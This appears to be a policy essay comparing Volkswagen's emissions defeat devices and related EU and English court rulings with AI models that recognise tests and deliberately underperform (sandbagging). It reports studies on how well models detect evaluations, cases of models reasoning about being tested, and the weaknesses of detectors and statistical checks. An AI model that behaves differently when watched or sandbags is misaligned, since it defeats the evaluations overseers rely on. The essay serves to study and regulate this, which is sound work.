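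A high score deserves more trust than a low one. Once reviewers have ruled out cheating and the score is too far above the limit for luck to explain, the model can do the tasks. No later method can reverse that finding, so an authority could reasonably treat it as settled. A score below the limit shows only what the model did on that date, with the effort the testers spent.

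## Cars and AI models that behave differently when tested

A driver who spots a speed camera can brake, pass it at 50 km/h and speed up again. The camera's reading is correct, but the police cannot use it to determine the car's speed over the next kilometre, even if they subtract 3 km/h for measurement uncertainty. An uncertainty margin covers the possible difference between a reading and the true value during the test. It cannot cover a later change in behaviour, because the size of that change does not depend on the instrument's accuracy. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently when tested, and AI models may learn to do the same in training.

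### Software that recognised the laboratory

Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), of West Virginia University, tested three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on the road with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Even a 50% instrument error could not explain a reading of 15 times the limit.

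In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. The cars' software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times what the standard allowed, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software recognised a test from signs that included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure, according to an EPA list quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

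A regulator using a margin to cover a factor of 40 would have had to cut the laboratory limit to one-fortieth. Cars from honest manufacturers would have failed, while a manufacturer willing to rig the test could have tuned its cars to perform even better during it.

### The European ban and its exceptions

The EU banned "defeat devices" in its 2007 emissions regulation. A defeat device is any element of design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter to adjust the emission controls, and that makes them less effective in conditions expected in normal use. The regulation allows such a device if it is needed to protect the engine from damage or accident and keep the car safe to drive, if it works only while the engine is starting, or if the official test already substantially includes the conditions in which it works.

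The Court of Justice interpreted these rules in 2020 in a French case (C-693/18) about software that cut NOx by almost half during approval tests, according to Agence Europe's *Court says tampering with vehicle emission control systems is illegal*. The software also reduced engine clogging, but the court held that this did not justify it, because clogging and ageing are a foreseeable part of normal operation and not "damage". It also held that "normal use" means real driving in the EU, not the laboratory cycle.

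In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union extended this to software that did not need to recognise a test. Volkswagen had updated a customer's car in 2017, and afterwards the exhaust cleaning worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The update was meant to replace banned software, and the German authority had authorised it, according to the court's press release. The laboratory test took place inside this "temperature window", but much ordinary European driving falls outside it, so the court treated the window as a defeat device.

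It also read the engine exception narrowly. A manufacturer must show that there is an immediate risk of damage or accident that makes driving hazardous, and that no other technical solution existed when the car was approved. A device that operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions cannot qualify.

In a later case, Volkswagen argued that the German authority would have approved its software if asked (*CM and DS v Volkswagen AG*, 2025). The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that even an actual approval does not free a manufacturer from liability, because the authority may not have confirmed that the device is lawful (the court's *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability*, 2025). The same applies to devices that a manufacturer installs after the sale.

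### An English court requires intention

English courts use the same definition but interpret it differently. About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars sued a range of manufacturers, and Cockerill (2026) decided the first test cases in July, in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*. The owners alleged roughly 40 defeat devices and said that about seven of these recognised the test cycle.

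Most of the allegations failed. According to the summary in the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device requires an intention to make the emission controls work differently when they sense a test, and it is not enough that the controls work less well outside the test. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the owners' lawyers called this significantly narrower than the law elsewhere in Europe. In October the judge refused permission to appeal, so the owners have to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026)).

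The wording seems to fit the European reading better, since the only purpose stated is adjusting the emission controls, not passing a test. But Cockerill had a practical reason for caution, because on the owners' interpretation a car would break the law if it briefly reduced its exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10 °C. Nearly every diesel car of that generation would then contain a prohibited device.

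### A test that is harder to recognise

A ban only works if somebody finds the device, so the EU also introduced a road test, partly to thwart "rigged software", according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities* (2018). Traffic, weather and route vary from one drive to the next, so software has no fixed pattern to detect. If a car cleans its exhaust whenever driving resembles a road test, it also does so in most real driving, which is the purpose of the law.

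Authorities also test cars already in use. A 2018 regulation requires member states and the Commission to run these tests and to check for defeat devices, and the Joint Research Centre has carried out the Commission's share since 2020. The Centre had measured excess NOx on the road as early as 2012, three years before the scandal. At that time, cars only had to pass the laboratory test, so the measurements alone changed little.

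### Recognition, conduct and underperformance

AI researchers distinguish between a model's ability to recognise a test and how it behaves as a result. A model may recognise a test and behave as usual, or it may change its behaviour, for example by refusing more requests because they look like traps. Sandbagging is the special case in which the model deliberately performs worse than it can.

The effect on a score depends on how these combine. Let q_T be the share of tests that a model takes for tests, and q_U the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Let a be its success rate when it believes it is in a test, and b its success rate when it does not. Then, for tasks of equal difficulty,

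success rate in real use − test score = (q_T − q_U) × (b − a).

If a and b are equal, a model's ability to recognize tests does not bias its test score. If the model cannot distinguish tests from real tasks, q_T and q_U are equal, and the score is right on average even if the model's behavior depends on whether it classifies a task as a test.

Suppose an AI model called Heron classifies 85% of tests and 50% of real tasks as tests. It succeeds on 40% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 60% of the rest. It therefore scores 43% in testing and 50% in real use, a gap of 7 points. If it classified every task correctly, the gap would be 20 points.

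A legislature that knew the four numbers could add a margin to cover the 7 points. But a model that deliberately underperforms can adjust to the rule. If the law added 10 points to every score, a model trying to stay below the threshold would only need to score 10 points lower.

### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models classified 746 records of conversations and computer work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

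The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts through tools.

Models also mistake real use for tests. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, six models labelled records of real coding work as tests about half the time. The question put to the models mentions testing, which may make them more likely to label a record as a test. AUROC is less sensitive to this because it depends only on how the models rank the records.

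These figures are also uncertain. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised its AUROC by up to 0.08. The style of the model that had produced a real conversation could also change the ranking of the models under test. The conversations came from public sources, which probably differ from any developer's real traffic.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite two findings on what models write in their reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported in its system card, published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the rate for that model rose from 20% to 80% during training. The true rates may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

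### What recognition does to the results

There is good evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Several research teams, including Anthropic's, altered the internal signals associated with this recognition and found that models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. Most of this evidence is about whether models behave well, not how capable they are. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and they say it is an open problem whether models act on it without being asked. A capability threshold needs q_T, q_U, a and b, and their work gives only rough values for the first two.

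Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for AI models. Volkswagen's software always made the cars look cleaner, but a model that recognises a test might hold back and score lower, or exploit the test to score higher, for example by looking for the expected answer.

Researchers have shown that models can selectively underperform when told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) also cites work in which some models did so without being told to, as part of wider scheming. Neither finding shows how often models do this in an ordinary capability test.

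One way to look for deliberate underperformance comes from psychologists who examine people suspected of faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right. A score of 15 or less would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* were told to do badly, they favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers, and this check can miss that. The check also cannot work for tests of breaking into computers, because a model that guesses already scores about zero and no score can be lower than zero.

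### Where the analogy fails

A car's defeat device is a design choice. In the English case, for example, somebody at the company had chosen the temperature at which the exhaust cleaning was reduced. Experts could examine the software, restore earlier versions and test the cars again. Even so, their reports ran to more than 10,000 pages, and the High Court found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate the effect of one setting on NOx emissions.

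An AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone programming it to. Apollo Research found that reasoning about how it was being tested emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from training meant to improve its capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes how underperformance could arise by mistake. A developer might try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it, or try to train a model not to refuse requests but instead teach it to carry them out badly. Someone could also deliberately train a model to fail tests, which would be a defeat device in the full sense.

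If AI law required intention, as the English judgment does for cars, it would cover only deliberate cases. The European approach is based on effect, so it could also cover behaviour that nobody planned. But a model's score varies with the wording of a prompt, so an effect-based rule without a tolerance would make almost every model unlawful, the result Cockerill wanted to avoid for cars. A regulator could set the tolerance as a maximum difference between a and b, if testers learn to measure them.

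### A ban, a duty to look, or evidence from real use

A ban on training models to underperform in tests would be easy to justify and would not burden honest developers. However, it would not cover unintended underperformance, which may be more common. Banning models from recognizing tests would go too far, because developers do not know how to remove this ability reliably. A developer might respond by training a model not to mention tests, which would remove the visible sign of recognition but perhaps not the recognition.

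A duty to look for different behaviour under testing fits AI better because it does not depend on intention. EU law imposed a modest version of this duty on car manufacturers, who had to tell the approval authority how exhaust recirculation worked at low temperatures. A similar rule could require AI developers to publish recognition scores with their test results, as Li and colleagues recommend, and to report how those results change when testers suppress the internal signals of recognition.

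A search can miss the behaviour. Asking a model whether it recognises a test works only if the model answers honestly. Detectors that read a model's internal signals vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Outside testers often have no access to these signals. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) therefore looks for statistical tests that need only a model's scores, but these would have to distinguish deliberate failure from ordinary inability. An authority can also reach the wrong conclusion even when it examines the product, as the German authority did with Volkswagen's update.

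Evidence from real use is the closest equivalent to measuring cars on the road. Developers can compare test results with records of what their models do for customers. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having a new model write it, so developers can check the new model before release. When Li and colleagues tried this, traces of the original model's style remained even after they had replaced the last nine messages, so a replayed conversation differs slightly from a new one.

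The main drawback of testing AI models in real use, as testers do with cars, is that it may miss dangerous abilities. A tester can measure a car's NOx on any road because every drive produces exhaust, but a model shows that it can break into a computer network only if somebody asks it to, and few customers do. Years of harmless use may therefore say little about what it could do for a criminal. Testers also cannot make the task fully real, because they would have to let the model attack a company that had not agreed to it. Developers cannot observe most use of downloaded models.

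Of the three, a duty to look for models that behave differently when tested is the nearest workable equivalent before release, with a narrow ban for deliberate cases. Evidence from real use is more valuable as a later check, because one confirmed success can overturn a low test score. The law should then let the authority reopen the decision, and the developer should not be able to rely on having passed the test, as with Volkswagen's approval.
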